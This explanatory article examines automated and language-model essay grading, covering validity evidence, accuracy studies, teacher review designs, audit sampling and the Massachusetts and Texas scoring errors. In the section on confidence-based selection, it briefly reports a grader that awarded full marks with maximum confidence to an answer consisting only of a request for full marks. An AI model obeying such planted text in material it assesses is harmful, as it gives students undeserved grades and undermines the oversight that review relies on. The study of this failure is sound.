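A mark is valid for a particular use if there is good evidence that it measures what that use requires. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies published in 2014, are built around this idea. Under the *Standards*, testing organisations should also document the basis for using a scoring algorithm. One of the three bodies, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), has a training module called *Automated Scoring Overview* (2025), which covers the particular validity demands of automated scoring and includes a web application for training and testing a simple engine.

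High agreement with human markers is part of the evidence that a grading system works, but it can occur for the wrong reasons. An engine that only counts words would agree fairly well with human marks if the better writers in a year group also wrote more. Once students found out, the weaker ones could add 300 words of padding and get higher marks for worse essays. The engine would be the same, but length would no longer indicate quality, which was the only reason its marks had looked accurate. Corsi and colleagues cite research from before language models that found engines could match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary.

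The altered essays are one way to find out why the software's marks agree with human marks. Another is to compare both sets of marks with other evidence about the students. If human essay marks correlate with results on a reading test, the software's marks should correlate with them about as strongly. Experts can also check whether each measurement in a feature-based engine is related to good writing, but they can't do this with a language model. ETS treats an engine being hard to explain as a reason to require closer agreement with human marks.

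### Three language models and 761 psychology essays

The Cambridge-led study of 2026 is useful here because it covered several models, prompts and universities. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 761 essays by 125 psychology students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May, and the October paper by Corsi and colleagues both analyse these essays. The October paper is the more careful analysis, but it does not independently confirm the first.

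The researchers wrote 27 prompts by combining three choices:

- The model received no rubric, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- It received no information about how common each grade was, that information alone, or that information and a warning against giving too many middling marks.
- It gave a mark directly, assessed each criterion first, or chose a degree class before choosing a mark.

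The best prompt for each model was chosen using 153 essays. British universities mark out of 100 and divide the marks into classes, with a First at 70 and above, an upper second from 60 to 69, and lower classes below that. The table gives OpRaise's figures for the three models' combined marks.

| University | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
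| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

These figures include the essays used to choose the prompts, which could have made the models look more accurate than they were. But when Corsi and colleagues used only the other 608 essays, the matches with degree class were almost identical.

Even the 63% is less impressive than it looks, because giving every Cambridge essay in the October data a 65 would have produced the right class for the 53% that had human marks in the 60s. Giving every Manchester Metropolitan essay a 65 would have been right 36% of the time, slightly better than the models' combined mark. The models did rank the essays better than chance, as the QWK figures show, but their marks were little use for deciding a Manchester Metropolitan student's degree class.

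The pull towards middling marks described earlier explains part of this. It barely affected essays that people marked 60 to 64, which came out only 1.7 points too low on average. Warning the models about the problem did not improve any model's marks, and it made Claude's less accurate.

Correcting the marks afterwards only partly worked. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points and raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. Stretching the marks to match the spread of human marks raised QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6. A vendor that stretched its marks this way could truthfully advertise better agreement, as measured by QWK, even though the average error had increased.

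The two reports differ on essay length. OpRaise says that the models were oversensitive to language features, including length, and that these features had a broadly negligible effect on human marks. In the October analysis, a combined measure of length and information density also predicted human marks, and its effect on them was slightly larger than on the models' marks. Length may predict marks because longer essays contain more psychology. The effect of sentence complexity, described earlier, was the clearer fault. Together, the university and the measured features of the writing explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks.

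Each essay had only one official mark, so the human benchmark has to come from other studies, where correlations between markers on similar work range from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model reached a correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge, which is within that range, but 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan and 0.46 at Nottingham, both below it.

All three companies have since released newer models, and the study cannot show how well the new ones mark essays. A school should include plenty of very good and very weak essays in its own test to see whether a new model still gives too many middling marks, rather than reject it because an older model did.

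### The Estonian national exam

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, finding that OpenAI and Google models performed about as well as human markers. They used essays from a national trial exam in spring 2024, 781 by year 9 students and 764 by year 12 students, each marked by two assessors. They gave the models the official rubric, which has nine criteria worth up to three points each, but no marked examples. The models' marks tended to fall within the range of the human ones.

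Several differences from the British study could explain this. The Estonian essays were much shorter, nominally 200 words in year 9 and 400 in year 12, and the rubric split the judgement into small parts, some of which involve counting mistakes. The researchers also had two human marks for every essay, so they could allow for disagreement between markers, which the British team could not do.

This result calls for caution because a mark can easily fall within the human range when assessors disagree widely. In the most extreme case, one assessor gave 19 points out of 27 and the other gave zero, so any mark between those two would have qualified, though the researchers think this may have been a data error. The researchers also kept essays that scored zero because the student had barely written anything. Graders easily agree on such essays, which can raise the agreement figures for the whole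 set.

Software would have to improve on the current marking of the real exam. Two experts mark each year 12 essay without seeing each other's marks, and a third marks it if they differ by more than 30%. A third expert was needed for 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60% got a higher mark. Karjus and colleagues propose using software to support the assessors, who would remain responsible for the final score.

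### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the model, prompt and kind of task tested. In the British study, Gemini's typical error (root mean squared error) varied from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT's varied only from 8.8 to 9.5. Giving Gemini the full rubric increased its average error by 1.3 points. No prompt was best for all three models, and prompts that worked well at one university did not reliably work well at another, although the samples for that comparison were small.

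The same model and prompt also matched human marks less closely at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. In May, the University of Cambridge suggested that this was because Manchester Metropolitan had a wider range of grades. By October, Corsi and colleagues had calculated that the mix of grades accounted for only about an eighth of the difference in average error between the two universities. The models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan even on essays with similar human marks. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking, but the researchers could not tell which.

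A school needs to know when its grading software changes. Companies sometimes update a model without changing the name their customers see, so the contract should require notice of updates, or the school should use a fixed version where the company offers one. Editing the prompt also changes the system, even if the edit only addresses a small complaint about spelling.

If the school keeps the essays and their human marks, it can repeat the test on a new version in a day. The old essays are enough for a new model or prompt, but a new kind of task needs new essays and new human marks. The school should keep some essays out of all prompt-writing, or the prompt will gradually be fitted to the test set. It also helps to list the students whose results change between versions. An update that corrects 30 wrong fails and creates 20 new ones improves the average, but someone should read those 20 essays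 before the school accepts it.

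## Designing human review that catches errors

Testing shows how often a grading system is wrong, but not which of next term's essays it will mark wrongly. Schools usually rely on a teacher to catch these errors by reviewing the software's marks before they become final. How many the teacher catches depends on what they can see while reading and whether they have already decided on their own mark.

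### The Greek teacher experiment

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In this experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed an exercise that had already been given a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and the teachers saw a list showing which answers were right. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an AI system had.

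They also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off in either version.

| Version | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
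|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

According to the paper's headline figure, the AI label made the gap 22% larger when the mark was harsh. That percentage is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the colleague group's average gap. The adjustment comes from a regression that compares teachers in the same county and subject and controls for factors such as age, experience and how generously they had marked a practice exercise. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%, and the confidence interval includes both figures. Both differences are a fraction of a point out of ten, and the 22% does not mean that 22% fewer teachers corrected the mark.

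The 1.4-point gap under the colleague label is more worrying, because nearly half of a three-point error remained after review by teachers who had been told which answers were right. Anchoring is the likely reason, but the experiment cannot show how much of the gap it caused, because every teacher saw a mark and some might have given a 7 anyway. If the visible mark caused even a quarter of the 1.4 points, it did more harm than the AI label, and hiding that a mark came from software would then not fix the larger problem.

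For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. The confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, although the difference between the two versions was significant in a model combining them. Whatever the label, teachers also left more of the lenient error uncorrected, perhaps because they were reluctant to give anyone 2 out of 10.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark makes an AI system look competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because they asked teachers for their opinion of the grader only after the teachers had chosen a mark. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's even in the harsh version, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its ability.

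The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and unclear among the rest. Some of these groups' confidence intervals overlap, so the results do not justify choosing older reviewers. General scepticism about AI does not seem to be enough protection, since the effect appeared even though the teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all.

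Each teacher reviewed one invented exercise in a survey that typically took seven minutes, and no student was affected. With a real essay, nobody has labelled the good and bad parts beforehand. The teacher might rely more on the suggested mark because the judgement is harder, or might read more carefully because the result matters.

The harsh and lenient versions are also missing from the study's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), which describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups. The finding that direction matters therefore needs replication more than the word "preregistered" suggests.

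### Other experiments on what reviewers see

Other information on the screen can affect a mark too. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same course paper with different reports from a made-up tool for detecting AI writing. Teachers gave the paper an average of 73 out of 100 when the report showed 7% AI content, 61 when it showed 87%, and 52 when the 87% report also highlighted four ordinary sentences in red.

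Some teachers may have deliberately marked down a paper they thought the student had not written. But they also rated its logical structure lower, which does not depend on who wrote it. The experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast, so real detection reports may have smaller effects. The result is still a good reason to keep these reports from anyone deciding a mark.

It also matters whether reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested trainee teachers at a Chinese university on classroom decisions. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement. One group chose a response and a reason for it before seeing the AI's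 advice, and could then change both. Another group saw the advice first.

| AI advice | Right answers, judged first | Right answers, saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant. If these estimates are accurate, judging first loses one percentage point when the AI is right and gains 16 when it is wrong, so it helps overall if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. However, the true loss could be larger than one point, Yan did not preregister the analysis, and choosing a teaching response is a different task from marking an essay.

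In about 10% of the cases with misleading advice, even people who judged first changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. A school that asks teachers to mark first should therefore save that first mark instead of letting them overwrite it once the software's mark appears.

An explanation can make a wrong mark more convincing, although vendors often offer explanations as a safeguard. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside education, explanations raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people reject wrong advice; 40.0% rejected it without an explanation and 37.7% rejected it with one.

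*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found something similar in fact-checking. People relied too much on the AI's verdict when it came with evidence and reasoning, or with the AI's confidence. When they saw only the evidence, they did no worse than people without help on claims the AI got wrong. This suggests that essay-grading software should point to the passages relevant to each criterion and leave the mark to the teacher, although neither study tested that.

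Software can also help graders write comments without showing them a mark. In a field experiment, *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants received an AI-written draft of their feedback only after they had finished grading. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, in which students whose teaching assistants could use AI suggestions wrote better revisions than students who got feedback from the teaching assistants alone.

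The comments need checking too, because a teacher who corrects a mark but not the comment leaves the student with an explanation of the original, wrong mark. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) calls feedback that is wrong about what a student understood "worse than useless".

Two registered trials could properly measure anchoring on AI marks because each includes teachers who get no AI help. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) planned to compare no suggestion, an AI grade, and an AI grade with an explanation among about 1,500 teachers. *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) planned to give 3,000 teachers a real handwritten script, with a third of them using an AI assistant designed to be either fair or systematically harsh.

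Neither registry entry lists any results. In August 2026, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* still described the work on AI and teachers' biases as a future project. It also says the Greek study's researchers are developing a training programme for teachers who oversee AI. Until someone tests such training, a school should not count on it to offset a poor review design.

### Comparing the designs

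| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks the engine's visible mark | Obvious errors, such as a total on the wrong scale | Plausible errors of a point or two | Few changes, very short reading times |
| The engine marks, then a person marks blind | Most errors that the two do not share | Shared errors | The marks agree more often than they did in testing |
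| A person marks, then the engine marks separately | Slips by the person | Human errors that the engine repeats | Reviewers almost always side with the same marker |
| People mark only uncertain or borderline answers | Errors the engine is unsure about, or close to a cut score | Confident errors away from the cut score | None, unless people also mark some of the accepted answers |

#### Checking a visible mark

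Most classroom tools suggest a mark that the teacher can accept or change, which is quick and easy to set up. But a school cannot tell from the number of changes whether the checking works. If teachers change 2% of the marks, the AI may be very good or the teachers may not be reading the essays. A school can test this by planting errors, much as English exam boards put answers with an agreed mark into examiners' work. Someone gives wrong suggested marks to 20 essays with known reference marks and mixes them in with the others. If the suggested mark is 5, the reference mark is 8 and the teacher settles on 6.5, the teacher has corrected half of the error. The school removes the planted marks before any student sees them.

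Reading times are a cruder check, but they take no extra work to collect if the software records them. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on an 800-word essay can't have read it properly.

Williamson recommends that a second person mark the work when a teacher disagrees with the engine. This makes sense for an exam, since the first teacher has already seen the engine's mark and may have corrected only part of the error, though it may seem excessive for homework.

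#### Blind second marking

Blind second marking avoids the anchor altogether:

1. The engine marks the essay, and the system hides the mark and any comments.
2. A person marks the essay from the rubric.
3. The system compares the two marks.
4. If they differ too much, a third reader marks the essay without knowing either mark.

An essay should go to a third reader whenever its two marks fall on opposite sides of a cut score, however close they are. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, a rule that sent only two-point differences to a third reader would catch 10 essays and miss the 120 on which a one-point difference decided whether the student passed.

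The school also has to decide how to set the final mark for the other pairs. It can average the two marks, but if the engine marks a group of students two points too low, averaging still leaves them one point too low. Using the person's mark avoids that, and the school then uses the engine only to raise queries.

Human review still misses errors that people and the engine share, such as marking essays down for dialect. Unusually high agreement between the two marks can mean that the marking is no longer blind. If they matched on 70% of essays in testing and match on 90% in use, the second marker may have found a way to see the first mark.

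#### Software as the second marker

In one design, a person marks every essay, and the engine marks separately to find essays that need another look. *Principles of AI use in marking* notes that this avoids anchoring and gives exam boards an extra way to monitor markers. Ofqual (2026) considers AI promising for quality assurance and marker training, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) compared GPT's marks with an instructor's and similarly recommends using the model as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies.

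The engine's weaknesses determine which human errors it can find. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested marked first-class work too low. Suppose an engine with the same fault gives 63 to an essay that deserves 75. A careful examiner who gives it 75 will trigger a query, while a careless one who gives it 63 will not. Checking marks this way could put pressure on examiners who recognise excellent work, especially if an exam board also uses the queries to decide who needs retraining.

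Whoever settles a query should mark the essay before seeing the two marks, and should not know which came from the software. Williamson adds that exam boards should monitor whether some groups of students get more queries than others, for example because of language patterns unrelated to the quality of the answer.

#### Sending selected answers to people

Many systems can report how confident they are in each mark, so a school can accept the marks above a chosen threshold and send the rest to people. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of marks with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct (*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, 2026). That paper found that asking a language model to state its confidence worked better than methods based on repeated sampling. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier systems that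 used a separate set of marked answers to set the threshold, so that errors among the accepted marks stay below a chosen limit.

*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that accepts the marks it is confident in and leaves the other answers to people. Across three sets of short answers, it accepted 35% to 65% of its own marks, so people would still have to mark the rest. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was at least 0.80 for the accepted marks and 0.347 higher than for the rejected ones, so the confidence figures did separate easy answers from hard ones.

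A later demonstration, *CHiLLER* (2026), tested the idea on answers from a real exam. How well the grader's confidence matched its accuracy depended strongly on the course, so a confidence threshold that works in biology may fail in history. In one test, a poorly adapted version of the grader gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that contained only a request for full marks.

Suppose an engine accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and 95% of those marks are right. Then 30 wrong marks go out unreviewed. If the engine is overconfident in another course and only 85% are right, 90 wrong marks go out, and the teacher's screen looks the same. A school can detect the difference only if people also mark a random sample of the accepted answers, which is one purpose of an audit.

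A simpler rule selects answers for human review by the AI's mark instead of its confidence. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's mark when it gives full credit and having people mark mainly the partly correct or ambiguous answers. This protects students from wrong deductions, but it lets undeserved full marks through and would accept full marks for the answer in which the student asked for them.

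For a pass or fail decision, the answers near the cut score matter most. The larger the engine's errors, the wider the band of scores that people should re-mark. For the earlier test, with 60 marks, a cut score of 30 and a typical error of two marks, the table gives the chance that a student who deserves exactly 30 fails without a person seeing the work.

| Marks that people check | Engine unbiased | Engine one mark too low for the student's group |
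|---|---|---|
| 28 to 31 | 11% | 23% |
| 26 to 33 | 1% | 4% |

Even the wider band misses very large errors. If the engine gives 15 to an unusual essay that deserves 40, the mark is far from the line and nobody reads the essay. Reviewing essays with low confidence as well as those with marks near the line should catch more errors than either rule alone. Reviewers should still mark blind, and mixing in some other essays helps keep them from assuming that every essay they see is borderline.

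Any method of selecting answers for human review also has the fairness problem of hybrid scoring. If human markers are one mark more generous than the engine, a student gains a mark just by being selected. Williamson therefore wants exam boards to check which students the system selects as well as whether it selects the right answers.

### The efficiency dilemma

Schools and exam boards want automated marking mostly because it saves people's time. But as Williamson describes, accountability seems to require that a person really considers each mark, which means reading the essay and judging it against the rubric, and that is most of the work of marking. Full human review therefore saves no time, while anything less leaves some students with a mark that nobody has judged.

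City & Guilds, a British awarding body for vocational qualifications, tells assessors in its guide for colleges and training centres to review every submission in full, and holds them accountable for the marks. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) leaves open the minimum human involvement needed for high-stakes marking. Whether a given amount satisfies a regulator is a separate legal question.

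One reply to the dilemma is that checking is faster than marking. In a medical training study, *Virtual patients and standardized patients combined training*, AI scoring cut teachers' grading time from about 15 minutes a case to 7. The time figures don't show how many errors the teachers caught, and if they saved time by reading less, they may have caught fewer errors. Teachers also lose some of the saving when the AI's mark is poor. One maths teacher in the Washington state pilot told Tian and colleagues that if the grading did not fit the class's expectations, "I have to re-do it anyway."

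Another reply is to review only part of the work. The makers of *Pensieve Grader* (2025), a tool for handwritten science and maths, estimate that it saves 40% to 80% of grading time. They assume that teachers review every low-confidence mark and a small share of the others, typically about 5%. Their formula is

time with the tool = t × (N − c)

where t is the average time to grade one answer, N is the number of answers, and c is the number that the tool marks correctly with high confidence. The formula counts no time for those c answers, but teachers do not know in advance which of the confident marks are correct. To find all the wrong ones, they would have to look at all the confident marks. If they check a random 5% instead, they will find about 5% of the errors. The estimate of the time saved may be reasonable, but only for a school that accepts most of the confident errors.

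*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) shows why organisers of large exams are still interested in AI grading. About 20 people took two and a half days to mark one stage of selection for a physics olympiad team, often working more than 12 hours a day. At a later stage, the AI's marks produced the same top five students as the examiners' marks, in a different order. But some high-confidence AI marks differed from the official ones, so the paper recommends using confidence to decide what to review first and having an examiner check every mark before it becomes final. The paper could not measure whether AI saved time because it had no records of human grading time.

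Software can also replace one of two human markers. This is probably the best option for exams that already use double marking, such as Estonia's year 12 essay, because a person still reads every essay in full. The table shows the hours for 1,000 essays that each take ten minutes to mark, excluding third readings. The five-minute check and the 30% share are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Hours of human work |
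|---|---|
| Two people mark every essay | 333 |
| One person marks every essay | 167 |
| The engine and one person both mark every essay | 167 |
| A person checks each visible mark for five minutes | 83 |
| People blind-mark 30% of the essays | 50 |

Replacing one of two human markers with the engine halves the time people spend marking. If a single teacher currently does the marking, adding the engine saves no time, although it may catch some of the teacher's mistakes.

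Splitting the rubric so that the engine marks grammar and a person marks the argument is less promising than it sounds, because the person would still have to read the whole essay. Williamson also warns of double-crediting, which could happen if the engine gave marks for clear writing under language and the person gave marks for it again under argument.

More radically, experts could monitor only the statistics, such as average marks and how they change from year to year. This takes very little time per essay and could reveal that an engine has become harsher overall, but it cannot find the one student whose unusual essay got a 15.

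The table also leaves out the time needed to test the engine first. If two people mark 1,000 essays for the test, that takes 333 hours, but only 167 are extra because someone had to mark each essay once anyway. A school that then has people mark only 30% of its essays saves 117 hours a year, so it needs almost a year and a half to make up the extra time, and longer if it audits the accepted marks. An exam board with 100,000 essays would make it up within the first exam, although England's exam boards rarely reuse questions and might have to repeat part of the test for every paper.

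## Finding wrong scores after marking and correcting the records

Any review that saves time lets some wrong marks through, and in a student's record they look like any other score. They may still be found if a teacher or parent complains, an auditor draws the essay in a random sample, or the organisation that issued the score rechecks its work. Massachusetts and Texas both use automated scoring engines on their state tests, and both have recently had to correct scores after issuing them.

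### The 2025 scoring error in Massachusetts

In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' essays did not fit their scores on the state MCAS tests, and told the principal and district leaders in the middle of the month. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, re-marked three essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and Crocker-Roberge gave it six.

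After the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) heard about the problem, its contractor, Cognia, investigated and arranged to have the affected essays rescored. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores. The state also rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches. DESE said the repair was made in early August and blamed a "temporary technical issue", but did not say what had failed.

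The errors affected 145 districts. DESE said they affected an average of one or two students' scores per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district, so the two figures probably measure different things.

The correction came before families were due to get the official results in late September. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gave districts from August 6 to August 11, four working days in the school holidays, to report discrepancies, and ruled out reviewing later reports. Boston.com describes the teacher's mid-July report as falling within the discrepancy period, so districts may have had an earlier chance to see essay scores. Under the published rules, though, a teacher who first compared the essays with the scores in September would have been too late to get an error reviewed, even if a zero should have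 been a six.

### How many essays an audit needs

A random audit could have found the problem without the teacher. Suppose a share p of all marks is wrong and an auditor draws n essays at random. The chance that the sample contains no wrong mark is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the auditor sets that expression equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

In Massachusetts, p was 1,400/750,000, or about one essay in 536. n is approximately 3/p, or three times 536, which is about 1,600. Marking 1,600 essays at ten minutes each takes about 267 hours, which is little work for a state that scores 750,000.

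Sampling an essay with a wrong mark only helps if the auditor recognises the error. A zero that should be a six is easy to notice, but a five that should be a six looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. If auditors recognise only half of the wrong marks they see, they need to check about twice as many essays to find the same number of errors.

| Share of marks that are wrong | Essays needed if auditors recognise every wrong mark | Essays needed if they recognise half |
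|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 536 (Massachusetts) | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The sample size depends mainly on how rare the errors are, and much less on how many essays there are. A district with 5,000 essays and the same error rate would have about nine wrong scores, and would have to check about 1,400 essays for a 95% chance of finding one. Small organisations can't expect to find rare errors through their own random checks, so they depend on the vendor or the state to audit across all the organisations it serves.

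A clean audit can still miss many errors. If an audit of 1,600 essays finds no wrong marks, the true error rate could still be close to one in 536, which in Massachusetts would mean another 1,400 students with wrong scores.

### Why the second readings raised no alarm

Massachusetts already had people check far more scores than this. For grades 3 to 8, the engine gives the first score and trained people score 10% of the answers as a check, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grade 10, both the engine and a person score every essay. The engine also sends any essay it cannot score to a person.

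If the 10% was a random selection from all 750,000 essays, people read about 75,000 of them, including about 140 of the 1,400 with wrong scores. The chance of missing all 1,400 would have been practically zero. Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10% may not be enough human scoring for high-stakes results. That may be true for other reasons, but sample size was probably not the weakness here, because a random sample one-fortieth the size should have included three or four of the wrongly scored essays.

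DESE's statement does not explain why the second readings failed to expose the fault. There are at least four possibilities, and each would call for a different repair:

- The fault came after the comparison, for example when the system saved or transferred the scores. People would then have agreed with the engine while the student's record held something else. An audit should therefore start from the score in the record.
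- The people's scores replaced the engine's on the essays they read, which would have corrected those essays without anyone asking why the scores differed.
- Staff watched only the overall agreement. If people and the engine normally give the same score to 70% of essays, 140 bad ones among 75,000 would lower that to 69.9%.
- The fault affected only some batches, and people's sample happened to come from others.

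The third possibility is the easiest to guard against, because someone can individually check each essay whose two scores differ by, say, four points or more. If only one in ten of the 140 essays had been as far off as the worst one in Lowell, readers would have produced about 14 such gaps, and several from the same day would have been a strong hint.

More testing beforehand would probably not have helped, because a trial cannot catch a temporary fault that arises years later. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) heard that an engine had already rescored nearly 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests in a trial, after a pilot in which its scores very closely matched those of expert scorers.

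### Texas and the rise in zeros

Texas has used an engine since December 2023 for the written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a hybrid process:

1. The engine scores every answer written in English. People score all the answers on the Spanish tests.
2. At least 25% of the answers go to trained people. Part of this group serves as a check on the engine.
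3. People also get the answers on which the engine has low confidence, often because they are on the border between two scores, and those it identifies as unusual. Unusual answers include ones that are very short, mostly copied or apparently off topic.
4. If a person has scored an answer, that score is the one that counts.

Before the state uses the engine on a question, the engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other, and it must give a similar spread of scores.

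Zeros for writing rose sharply on the first tests scored this way. Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students were getting zeros, depending on their grade level. State officials gave other reasons for the low scores on the first round, including that many of the students were retaking the test. This is plausible, because students who have already failed once would be expected to do worse than a normal year group. It explains less about the spring tests, which most students take for the first time. When several districts later sued the state, Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing, testified that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement.

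A harsher engine and weaker writing would both increase the number of zeros, so the number alone cannot show the cause. The direct test is to have people mark a random sample of the zeros without knowing the original score. In March 2024 the state offered districts a more limited check. According to the Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), districts could find out how many of their zeros were blank, how many were unscorable for another reason and how many contained text. They could then make an appointment to read the responses that contained text, but could not ask for explanations or rescoring at the appointment, because the state might reuse the questions. People presumably gave some of those zeros, since unusual answers go to a human scorer.

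### Reading the rescoring figures

Anyone who doubts the score on a written answer can request that a person mark it again through the district's testing staff, but few did at first. The table combines figures from Menchaca's report for the *Texas Tribune* with earlier ones from The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The percentages in the last column are calculated from those figures.

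| Spring reading tests | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July | About 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

The growth in requests doesn't show that scoring got worse. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed it to press coverage and to superintendents talking to each other. The 2024 figure is also a doubtful baseline, because Dallas says it alone sent more than 4,600 answers for review that year. Dallas may have counted answers while the state counted tests, or it may have included other rounds of testing.

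The 2026 rescoring figures don't measure the share of all scores that were wrong. Scores rose on about 21% of the rescored tests, but somebody had chosen those tests because their scores looked too low. The state stresses that fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests changed. Using that figure as an error rate assumes that every unchallenged answer was scored correctly, although people requested rescoring for only about 2% of the 3.2 million students who took the tests.

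The result also depends on Texas's rescoring rule, which lets a score rise but never fall. Suppose two equally good markers give the same score to 70% of essays, and the second is equally likely to score the rest higher or lower. If the second marker rescored a random set of essays under the Texas rule, 15% would go up even though the first marker had done nothing wrong. Districts choose essays whose scores look too low, so they should expect more than 15% to rise, and the overall 21% is weak evidence of any fault.

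A Texas court made a related point in July 2025, when it ruled against the districts that had sued. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" That is a good reason not to read much into a one-point change, but it is less convincing for the third-grade tests that Dallas sent in that year. Scores rose on about 85% of the roughly 450 tests, and nearly 40% of the tests gained four points or more on a ten-point scale. Markers do not normally differ by that much; in the studies that Rhead and colleagues reviewed, they were within one mark of each other on six-mark questions at least 87% of the time. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests sent for rescoring. Something probably went wrong with the first scores for that grade, though these figures cannot show how many other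 third-graders it affected.

#### Computers and people as first markers

Computers had given the first score to 58% of the tests whose scores were raised in 2026, and people to the other 42%. This can be used to argue against automated scoring, because computers made most of the errors, or for it, because computers score about three quarters of the answers. Judging either argument requires the number of requests for each kind of first marker, which is missing. The next table shows what 13,300 raised scores would mean under three invented splits of the 64,489 requests.

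| Share of requests for computer-scored tests | Raised, computer first | Raised, person first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

Even the real split would not make the comparison fair, because people receive the borderline and unusual answers, on which any two markers are more likely to disagree. A fair comparison would need a test like the one described earlier, in which people and the engine separately score the same answers.

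### Who asks for a rescore

The district pays $50 for each request that does not raise the score. State officials quoted by San Antonio Report said the fee is older than the engine. Kelly Kovacs, a senior official in one district, thought it was meant to stop districts from sending back every test. At the 2026 success rate, a parent who had to cover the fee would have about a four in five chance of losing $50. Across the state, about 51,000 requests did not raise the score that year, which at $50 each comes to about $2.6 million.

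For comparison, the state estimates that having people score everything would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and take four to five times as many scorers. The extra cost is roughly $5 to $6 a student if spread over the reading tests alone.

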